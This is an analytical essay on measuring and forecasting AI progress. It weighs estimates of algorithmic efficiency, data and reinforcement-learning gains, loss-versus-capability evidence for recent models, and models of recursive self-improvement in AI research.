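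Other researchers fit an equation to many models at once, predicting performance from training compute and release date. They then convert the effect of the date into compute to get the rate of progress. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's review, used this method in a 2024 paper that produced the widely cited figure of 3-fold a year. The method uses more data, but its estimate depends on the form of the equation.

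The error bars on yearly efficiency gains run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold across the studies in the review, so Ho prefers to say that efficiency improves "several times per year". As a check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model took about as much compute to train and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He thinks this implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

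The researcher Parker Whitfill found a weakness in the statistical method of Ho's 2024 paper, which assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Suppose efficiency really triples every year, training compute grows 4-fold, and developers with ten times the compute also have algorithms twice as efficient. A statistician who assumes equal software will attribute the whole difference between large and small developers to compute. He will then overestimate the effect of compute, attribute too little of the yearly improvement to algorithms, and estimate that efficiency grows only 1.7-fold a year. If the developers with less compute have the algorithms that are twice as efficient, the error is reversed and the estimate is 8.7-fold.

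Ho accepts that this objection may be devastating to his own paper, and that true growth could be up to nine times slower than he estimated. If that factor applies to the continuous growth rate, the estimate falls from 3-fold a year to 1.13-fold.

Experiments avoid this problem. In an ablation, a researcher removes or reverts one improvement, keeps everything else the same, and measures how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. Because these experiments are expensive, the published ones have been small.

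### How one old change can look like yearly progress

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a small Transformer, varying parts such as the optimiser, which adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains over the older LSTM design multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the researchers measured only a 7.9-fold gain when they made all the changes at once.

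Improvements that other researchers had measured, in data, tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) and network design, brought the total to about 76-fold. Ho's 2024 paper had estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted this formula to each design:

loss − floor = A × C^(−α)

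C is training compute, and the floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so extra compute lowers the Transformer's loss faster. The Transformer's advantage, measured as how many times more compute the LSTM needs to reach the same loss, grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

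In the version of the study that Epoch AI reviewed, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trends to 10²³ FLOP gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. A later version gives a smaller total, 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for compute budgets in 2023. It divides this into three parts:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
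|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All the scale-independent changes together | 2.6-fold |

Changing the balance between model size and training data also saves more compute at larger scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that they should increase training data as quickly as model size. The older advice did little harm to small models, but by the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, correcting it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 46 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

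Suppose a developer adopted the Transformer in 2018 and has had no new ideas since, but has increased its training compute tenfold every two years. Its advantage over the LSTM would grow 2.4-fold every two years, or by more than 50% a year. A study comparing its models with LSTMs would record this growth as rapid algorithmic progress.

Gundlach and colleagues make the same calculation with the historical growth of compute. They consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it shows no improvement when measured against Transformers without mixture of experts, because its advantage over them stays constant at twofold.

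A forecaster can use the 63% figure if they also state the compute required for general AI in LSTM terms. But most forecasters start from today's best models, which are already Transformers, so they need the rate at which new methods improve on current ones.

Even with consistent units, a gain that depends on scale makes the forecast more sensitive to compute. In the first section's example, efficiency grows 3-fold a year and the endpoint is five orders of magnitude away. Suppose that 1.63 of that 3-fold growth comes from using old methods at larger scale, and the remaining factor of 1.84 from new ideas. The years to the endpoint are then:

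| Yearly growth in training compute | If efficiency gains do not depend on scale | If part of them does |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2-fold | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| None | 10.5 | 18.9 |

Both versions fit a period in which compute grew 4-fold a year, so a forecaster cannot use the historical trend to choose between them. They give very different dates for general AI if a shortage of chips or money stops compute from growing.

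The extrapolation is fragile. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days in total on eight GPUs. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate at 10²³ extends the trend by about six orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold instead of 3,360-fold, even with the fitted losses held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. LSTMs might also scale better than they did in these experiments, since researchers have spent years learning to tune large Transformers but have had little reason to do the same for LSTMs.

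The experiments are better evidence that the advantage grows with scale than of how large it is at the frontier. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on data.

Tom Davidson thinks forecasters can largely avoid the problem by measuring algorithmic progress over short intervals. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he guesses that AI companies measure theirs every few months. If he is right, little of the progress they record comes from old inventions becoming more valuable. A company that compares this quarter's recipe with last quarter's, at the scale it now uses, would not count the Transformer again, because both recipes include it. Davidson asks companies to publish such data because outsiders mostly have long historical series, which are the most vulnerable to the problem.

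### Five kinds of progress

"Algorithmic progress" also covers improvements that behave very differently over time. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) divides them into five kinds. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says he has no experience training language models and describes many of his figures as guesses.

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
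|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network designs, optimisers | The Transformer, then probably less than 10-fold from 2018 to early 2026 |
| Longer inputs | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Lower-precision arithmetic, faster code | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert examples, filtering, distillation | Important, but he has no figure |
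| Changes that efficiency does not describe | Reinforcement learning, images, tools | Important, but not a multiplier |

A gain of less than 10-fold over eight years averages less than about 1.33-fold a year. Byrnes thinks the 3-fold annual rate in Ho's 2024 paper is mostly an artefact of counting the Transformer's growing advantage as new progress.

Hardware tuning is the clearest case of a gain that cannot compound for long. A chip cannot do useful work more than 100% of the time, and each number takes up at least one bit. Engineers also have to repeat much of this tuning for each new generation of chips. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, and communication delays between them cut this to 40%, until better code restores it to 60%. The better code makes training 1.5 times faster, but the company has only regained its old efficiency on a larger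 cluster. A forecaster who multiplies the 1.5 by the growth in chips counts the same progress twice.

A reader of the essay collected figures that support this. Large training runs used about 30% of their hardware's peak speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 and 39% in 2025. No run on the reader's list used more than 55%.

Byrnes tests his classification on nanochat, a small language model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released with its training code. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73. That is a fall of about 600-fold in seven years, which Byrnes tentatively breaks down as follows:

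| Source of the saving | Factor | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 |
| Tuning for hardware | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| All four | 600 | 2.49 |

Effective compute is measured in operations rather than dollars, so cheaper hardware and better tuning, which mostly let a developer buy more operations, belong with the growth in training compute. The other two factors multiply to 40, or about 1.7-fold a year. Excluding the data factor lowers the rate to 1.26-fold a year. Byrnes chose the factors to multiply to 600 and did not measure them separately, so his example shows only that slow progress in learning algorithms is compatible with a large fall in cost.

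### How much of the progress is data

Byrnes's largest factor is data, and the AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks most estimates hide its role. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he argues that forecasters should track compute, algorithms and data separately instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic". His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). He considers their designs and training methods practically identical, and attributes nearly all of Qwen3's vastly better performance to data that is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks in benchmarks.

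The compute that good data saves depends on the task, and could be large for mathematics and zero for a task that nobody prepared data for. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth, and Llama 2 to an equally able child who has wandered in from the jungle. The drilled child does far better on the exam but knows less about the jungle. Similarly, he suggests that Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure internet forum posts from 2008, though he agrees that nobody needs that skill.

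He admits he has little detailed evidence, and proposes training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see whether the newer recipe or the newer data helps more.

Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because log loss is hard to compare across different training data. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the six years (1.51-fold a year), and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year).

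The recipe figure is close to Byrnes's guess for learning algorithms. Patel and Han also tested whether the two gains multiply. At one compute level, the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, and they concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. However, they measured the joint gain from 2019 to 2025 at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, while multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold.

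The shortfall is similar to the one in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, where the product of the separate gains was 21.7-fold and the measured combined gain was 7.9-fold. In both cases, the combined gain was about 30% smaller, in orders of magnitude, than the product. Both experiments were small, and benchmark noise may explain part of Patel and Han's result. Still, a forecaster who multiplies separately measured gains should expect the total to be too high.

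One result supports Millidge's claim that data gains are specific to tasks. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes patents, computer code, legal opinions and medical papers, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, which consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to. Patel and Han think the specialised text did little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They expect very different data to work best for other benchmarks, such as coding tests. The Pile was worse by their measure, but a forecaster interested in law or medicine might have measured an improvement.

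The gains may also shrink as models get larger. Patel and Han suspect, as Nesov does, that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which can absorb text of mixed quality. Most of the newer datasets were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection can improve the data only so much. Synthetic data, which AI models write, might overcome this limit, but Patel and Han did not test it.

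Other evidence does not clearly support either side. A critic of Byrnes's essay pointed out that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matches two families of models from 2023 on a common-sense test, using about a tenth of the compute. The critic attributed this to better algorithms. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had about twenty times as much text from books. Under either explanation, the older model was more efficient, which is direct evidence against the assumption that all developers have equally good software at a given date.

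### Evidence for continuing algorithmic gains

In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants have competed since May 2024 to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a set loss in the least time. They have broken the record many times, and because the dataset is fixed, the gains cannot have come from better data. This is good evidence that Millidge's argument does not explain all algorithmic gains, and that many small improvements to a well-studied design were still available.

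The speedrun does not support a constant yearly rate, however. Another reader of Byrnes's essay fitted a trend to the records and found that progress slowed after about the twelfth. Before then, each doubling of the number of records cut training time by about 43%, and afterwards by about 31%. At the later rate, halving the time again takes nearly four times as many records. The competition also measures time instead of operations, so tuning code for the hardware can improve results. The trend changed when participants adopted faster code for attention, and one 9% gain came from updating a software library.

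At least one of the speedrun's early improvements, the Muon optimiser, has worked at a much larger scale. One participant in the discussion estimates that it gives a roughly twofold saving. The developer of Kimi K2, a leading open model, added a step to Muon to keep training stable at that size, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. Small experiments can therefore produce improvements that carry over to larger models, although engineers may have to adapt them.

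Frontier developers report much faster progress than these small experiments would suggest. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has clarified that this includes reinforcement learning. Nesov replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than that. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

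Kaplan's post also compares log loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures for several OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), its report on the post:

| Model | Log loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
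| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. At the rate of 13 to 16 points a year given earlier, that is about a year and a half of progress, if the two versions of the index use similar scales. The improvement came mainly from reinforcement learning, which Ho's 2024 paper and the ablations did not cover. A rate measured on pretraining can therefore be too low for recent years, even if it was too high for the period it was measured over.

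The recent gains are also hard to explain by old methods becoming more valuable at larger scale, because that would require training compute to have grown. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

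Kaplan's account does not settle the dispute between Millidge and those who credit algorithms, because reinforcement learning needs a method and a supply of suitable tasks. If much of Anthropic's progress came from building practice tasks in mathematics and coding, that progress might be fast and narrow.

Pretraining progress has also sped up, at least at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses that the company published. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extrapolating the first line would have badly underestimated progress in 2026. The losses alone do not show how much of the change came from compute, data or algorithms. OpenAI also measured them on its own code, so training on more text of that kind would lower them without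 necessarily improving anything else.

### Which gains multiply across years

Changes to the core algorithm that save the same share of compute at every scale fit the simple formula for effective compute most closely. A forecaster can multiply their gains across years, with some discount for overlap. Patel and Han's experiment and Byrnes's breakdown of nanochat both give gains of about 1.25-fold a year for these changes.

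Gains that depend on scale can also multiply, but only while training compute grows and only when measured against the old method. A forecast that starts from today's models already includes most of the benefit of the switch to the Transformer.

Gains from better training data multiply on the tasks the data covers, for as long as developers can keep improving it. Forecasters can use these gains to predict performance on those tasks, but not progress towards an ability for which no one has made training data. Nesov's fruit argument applies most directly here. Gains from tuning for hardware are limited, and most are already counted in the growth of compute. Longer inputs and reinforcement learning have made new kinds of work possible, but forecasters have no good reason to expect equally large changes every year.

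These distinctions moderately change the date in the running example. The field reaches the endpoint in 4.6 years if efficiency grows 3-fold a year, in 6.3 years at Patel and Han's joint rate of 1.57-fold for data and recipes, and in 7.2 years at their rate of 1.24-fold for recipes alone. The two slower rates leave out reinforcement learning and any benefits that appear only at larger scale, so they work better as cautious assumptions than as best estimates. The acceleration in 2026 is a reason to expect faster progress, at least on the tasks that developers can measure.

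A better estimate requires the experiment that Millidge proposed, at a scale closer to the frontier. A developer would train models with a 2023 recipe and a 2026 recipe, each on 2023 data and on 2026 data, and repeat all four runs at several levels of compute. If the compute saving from the new recipe stayed the same as compute increased, forecasters could reasonably extrapolate it to larger models. If the saving grew, their forecasts of it would have to depend on how fast compute grows. The runs that use both the new recipe and the new data would show how much of the two savings remains when they are combined.

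The developer should then give all the models the same post-training and test them on two sets of tasks, one the 2026 data was meant to improve and one it was not. If the new data cut the compute needed tenfold on the first set but not at all on the second, a forecaster could not count that gain towards general AI. Four runs at 10²⁴ FLOP each would use 4% of the compute of one 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Only frontier developers have the old recipes, private data and computing power to run this test.

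## Whether more compute can replace a missing training method

Most of the gains in those experiments could also have been achieved by using the old training method with more compute. Critics such as Benson-Tilsen mean a different kind of improvement, which lets a model do things the old method could not achieve with any amount of compute.

### Savings and ceilings

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose a model trained by the old method with C units of compute gets this score on some set of tasks:

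old score = 80 × C / (C + 1)

The score is 40 at one unit of compute and approaches 80, without reaching it, as the developer adds more. If someone finds a method that makes each operation three times as effective, the score at compute C becomes 80 × 3C / (3C + 1). The old method can match that score at any C by using three times the compute. This gain fits the simple formula for effective compute exactly, but it leaves the limit at 80.

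Another improvement might keep the original curve and move the limit to 90, so that the score is 90 × C / (C + 1). To match it, the old method needs 9 / (8 − C) times as much compute:

| Compute used (C) | Old score | New score | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 70.0 | 78.8 | 9 |
| 7.9 | 71.0 | 79.9 | 90 |
| 8 | 71.1 | 80.0 | No finite value |

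The new method's lead grows only from 5 points to about 9. A researcher testing it would report a minor gain in effective compute at C = 1 and a ninetyfold gain at C = 7.9, and could report a millionfold gain even closer to 8. From 8 upwards, no amount of compute lets the old method catch up, so the gain cannot be expressed as a compute multiplier. Larsen's millionfold gain for the Transformer over the LSTM depended on similar arithmetic.

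Real data rarely show whether a curve has a ceiling or has just become very shallow. The difference hardly matters for a forecast covering a decade or two, because if the old method needs a billion times more compute to catch up, developers will run out of chips and electricity long before it catches up.

Post-training is a natural place to look for ceilings because it has changed more than any other part of training. Its early gains looked like ordinary compute savings. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues collected published enhancements such as tool use, better prompting and choosing the best of several answers. Most improved benchmark scores by more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a 20-fold increase. Any fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The equivalent increases in compute were finite, but these enhancements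 predate reasoning models.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

According to Eli Lifland, the AI Futures Model counts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. Yet the log loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4, where it was about 0.91, and GPT-5.2.

GPT-4.5 allows a rough estimate of how far the loss would have fallen if the four orders of magnitude had come from pretraining. Outsiders suppose that it used roughly ten times the training compute of its predecessors, and its loss was 0.876, which is 0.028 below GPT-4o's. Four drops of that size would have brought the loss to about 0.79. Even if each drop were somewhat smaller than the last, the total fall would be easy to see on the graph.

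Nearly all of the four orders of magnitude therefore came from post-training and from letting models reason for longer. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

On the index, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. If every tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points, matching the gain from o3's post-training would take about 160 times as much pretraining compute (2.2 orders of magnitude). This conversion is usable, but it rests on one model and assumes that the linear trend continues further than any developer has scaled pretraining.

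No developer had enough chips to train a model with four orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that another such step would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this would occupy at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. Four orders of magnitude would take 10²⁹ FLOP and, at the same ratio, 20 million GPUs. The flat losses of 2023 to 2025 are therefore poor evidence that pretraining had reached a limit, because chips were scarce and post-training was a cheaper way to improve the models.

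GPT-5 came out about 2.4 years after GPT-4, so the four orders of magnitude between them amount to 1.65 orders a year. At that pace, the endpoint in the running example, five orders away, is three years away. If two of the four orders came from a single change, the arrival of reasoning models, the pace without it was 0.83 orders a year and the endpoint is six years away.

### How far to trust the loss record

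GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same tokeniser, but GPT-4o uses one with a vocabulary about twice as large. Log loss is an average per token. A larger vocabulary tends to split the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict, so the average can rise even if the model predicts the code equally well. If the newer tokeniser produced 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 in GPT-4's units. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the graph may hide a real improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The tokeniser change cannot hide an improvement from GPT-4o to o3, because it came before that step.

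Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested that companies report bits per byte, which does not depend on the tokeniser. Microsoft has already measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with OpenAI's tokeniser. The model scored 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, says the shape of OpenAI's graph could be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. But every model was tested on the same text, so chance could produce a flat stretch followed by a steep one only if the text happened to suit some models better than others. Anthropic's measurements also show capability rising while loss stays flat, so that pattern is less likely to be an artefact.

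In METR's analysis of the steep stretch, Cotra and Denain use 13 OpenAI models, leave the newest internal one out of the fit, and date the acceleration to February 2026. Since then the loss has fallen 7.1 times as fast as before. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, blames a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the research that had piled up, and then quickly used computing power that it had not been able to exploit. gw does not insist that this is true but calls it the explanation to beat. OpenAI gives a similar one, attributing the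 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with automation in a smaller role.

If gw is right, much of the faster pace comes from catching up and will not last. The episode also shows that better reinforcement learning had not made up for a weaker base model, at least with the methods OpenAI was using. OpenAI had trained reasoning models since 2024 on base models with losses of about 0.90, and had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results began only when the loss reached about 0.76. Whether a stronger base model can make up for weaker reinforcement learning is still unknown, because the model at 0.76 also had the newer post-training.

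### Ord's exchange rates

In October 2025, Ord estimated how much of one kind of compute it takes to replace another. He began with two OpenAI charts showing how o1, the company's first reasoning model, scored on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Later results for o3 are fairly consistent with this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

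Earlier studies had found that 1,000 times as much inference is worth about 100 times as much training, which was the usual step from one GPT model to the next. Putting these together gives:

| Kind of compute | Increase worth one GPT generation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100-fold |
| Inference | 1,000-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000-fold |

The formula in Epoch AI's GATE model gives the same rate for inference when m is 1.5, the middle of m's range.

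Scaling up reinforcement learning was good value at first, even though it gave little improvement per unit of compute, because companies had been spending so little on it. If it adds 1% to the cost of training, ten times as much adds only 10%. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4, released in July 2025, had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. Ord concluded that the gains available at little extra cost were nearly exhausted.

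This account could explain a burst of progress without any change in the long-run trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A compute saving of fixed size would produce the jump but not the faster improvement that followed. Rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning from a tiny base could produce both, and improvement would then slow once that spending became large. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a similar slowdown. It estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024 and included a scenario in which the doubling time returned to 7 months by the end of 2026.

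The slowdown Ord expected has not shown up in the models' capabilities. According to Kaplan's compute figures, Anthropic kept improving its models in 2026 without vast training runs. Better practice tasks, reinforcement learning methods or base models must have made up the difference. Ord's rates cover the methods of 2024 and 2025 on one kind of mathematics problem, and he read them from charts with no numbers on the horizontal axes, so they are more useful as a description of that period than as a general law.

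### Where extra tokens stop helping

Lifland objected to using any fixed rate. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 could have matched GPT-5 with a million times as much inference if the 10,000-fold increase between them had come entirely from pretraining, or with 100 times as much if it had come entirely from reinforcement learning. Lifland compared these multiples with METR's measurements of how performance changes as models use more tokens.

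Lifland used GPT-4o because GPT-4 was not on METR's chart. GPT-4o's time horizon levelled off at about ten minutes, however many tokens it used, while GPT-5's went past two hours. GPT-5 was a little more expensive for tasks of about ten minutes. But for tasks of two hours, or even a bit more than twenty minutes, no number of tokens would be enough for GPT-4o, which Lifland described as essentially an infinite improvement in cost. He added that this is a simplification, because a model has some chance of success at every task length.

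These measurements look much like the made-up table. Someone who compared the two models on ten-minute tasks would conclude that GPT-5 was no advance, while the same comparison on two-hour tasks has no finite answer. Most of the work that matters to a forecast of general AI takes longer than two hours.

Lifland wanted to defend effective compute as a better guide than inference, and his evidence does count against treating inference as a substitute for training. GATE caps how far inference can replace training for this reason. But the same question applies to effective compute. Calling GPT-5 a 10,000-fold advance over GPT-4 implies that GPT-4's methods, with 10,000 times the compute, would have produced a model that can work for two hours without losing track of its task. Nobody has trained a model this way. GPT-4o's plateau concerns inference, so it does not prove that pretraining would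 also have hit a limit, but it gives us less reason to assume that it would not have.

Lifland also notes that once a model can do something at great expense, the cost tends to fall quickly. On one software benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 matched high scores of Sonnet 4.5, a model about two months older, with about a fifth of the tokens, although each token cost up to 1.7 times as much. A new method may therefore first extend what models can do, and ordinary improvements may then lower the cost. A compute-equivalent gain can describe the savings even if it cannot describe the initial increase in capability.

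### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Researchers have since fitted curves with explicit ceilings to reinforcement learning. In 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models with different recipes and fitted each run with an S-curve:

score = S₀ + (A − S₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, S₀ is the score before it starts, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

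Different training recipes levelled off at different scores. Several popular refinements, such as changing the order of the practice problems, mainly affected how quickly the score approached its ceiling, while others changed the ceiling. Refinements that only speed up the approach save compute, so a forecaster can treat them as a multiplier. But a developer whose recipe has a lower ceiling can never catch up by training for longer.

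These results are about the clearest evidence that both kinds of improvement exist, and that researchers can sometimes tell them apart using small runs. Khatri and colleagues predicted how a 100,000 GPU-hour run would progress from its early part. But the ceilings they measured are for one base model and one set of problems. A larger base model reached a higher ceiling, so pretraining compute could substitute for a better recipe to some extent, but the experiment does not show how much.

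### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Defenders of a single quantity can answer much of this by citing OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who holds that post-training draws out abilities the model already has. OpenAI built models specially trained to reason step by step because GPT-4 already showed skill at it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it. On this view, GPT-4o's ten-minute plateau reflects how OpenAI had trained the model to use its abilities, which still came from compute and data.

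There is some evidence that more compute can replace a missing training method. In one kind of experiment, researchers let a model attempt each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Yang Yue and colleagues did this in 2025 for models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems with a large number of attempts. In those cases, reinforcement learning had made correct answers more likely without extending the range of problems the model could solve. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer and found that, on some tasks, it succeeded where the base model failed on every attempt.

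Yue's result, where it holds, helps the defenders less than it might seem to. Suppose a task has 40 steps, one mistake ruins the result, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its reliability to 99% a step, the model succeeds about two times in three. Even if the base model already had the ability and training only drew it out, no company could have used it before the training, and for most real work nobody could have picked the one good attempt out of a trillion.

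Forecasts depend partly on whether a better base model needs less further training to bring out its capabilities. GPT-4.5's results suggest that it needs slightly less. Without special training in reasoning, GPT-4.5 scored well above GPT-4o on the index, but still below o1, whose base model had a higher loss. Kaplan agrees that loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but the scores show that a great deal also depends on what the developer does next. A limit on pretraining alone might therefore not restrain capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's concern that companies would respond to such a limit by getting more out of reinforcement learning.

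The evidence best fits the idea that pretraining and post-training each raise the limit on what the other can achieve. More compute can partly make up for a missing method, though nobody has measured over what range, and a good method can do little with a base model that is too weak. If so, multiplying their contributions gives reasonable results near the combinations developers have tried but becomes unreliable far from them.

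### Old post-training on new base models

OpenAI could test this by taking its existing base models with losses of about 0.90, 0.88, 0.82 and 0.76, giving each the kind of post-training that GPT-4 received in 2023, and measuring how long a task each can complete with as many tokens as it can use. If compute can replace the missing method, this time horizon should keep rising as loss falls, and the model at 0.76 should match or pass o3. If the horizon stayed near ten minutes for all four, that would mean the change in post-training had raised a ceiling on task length, and that it was a mistake to count the change as four orders of magnitude of effective compute.

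The opposite test would apply the best reinforcement learning of 2026 to GPT-4o's base model. If that model began to solve famous mathematical problems, then solving them would not require a base model with lower loss.

A serious complication is that, as OpenAI acknowledges, algorithmic progress can blur the line between the phases of training. Developers may now pretrain on text that reasoning models wrote. If so, a new base model has already absorbed some of the newer method, and a good result with old post-training would prove little. A strict test would need a large base model trained without such text, which means paying for a new pretraining run. Redrawing OpenAI's graph of losses with training compute on the horizontal axis, as Raschka asks, would be cheaper. It would show how much of the fall in 2026 came from larger runs, but not what the models could have done without the newer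 post-training.

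## Whether skill at AI research can close the other gaps

Those experiments could show that no affordable amount of compute can replace a particular missing training method. Even then, AI might help developers find that method.

The idea that skill at AI research can close the other gaps is the best reply to the critics because it is compatible with most of what they say. A tenfold gain in coding may do nothing directly for learning on the job, but it could speed up the research that supplies the missing ability. Forecasters could then track progress towards AI that does AI research and assume the other abilities will follow, which is roughly how the AI Futures Model works. But it is hard to know how large this indirect effect is and which abilities it would improve.

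### How the loop works

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange as a loop. Better algorithms, combined with training compute, produce a more capable model, which then helps researchers find improvements for the next model. The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

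Let A be algorithmic efficiency, C the model's capability and Ȧ the speed at which A improves. With the number of people and chips held fixed, the strength of the whole loop is:

strength = (effect of A on Ȧ) + (effect of C on Ȧ) × (effect of A on C)

The first term is the effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, so steady growth takes ever more research. If the total exceeds 1, growth keeps speeding up without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

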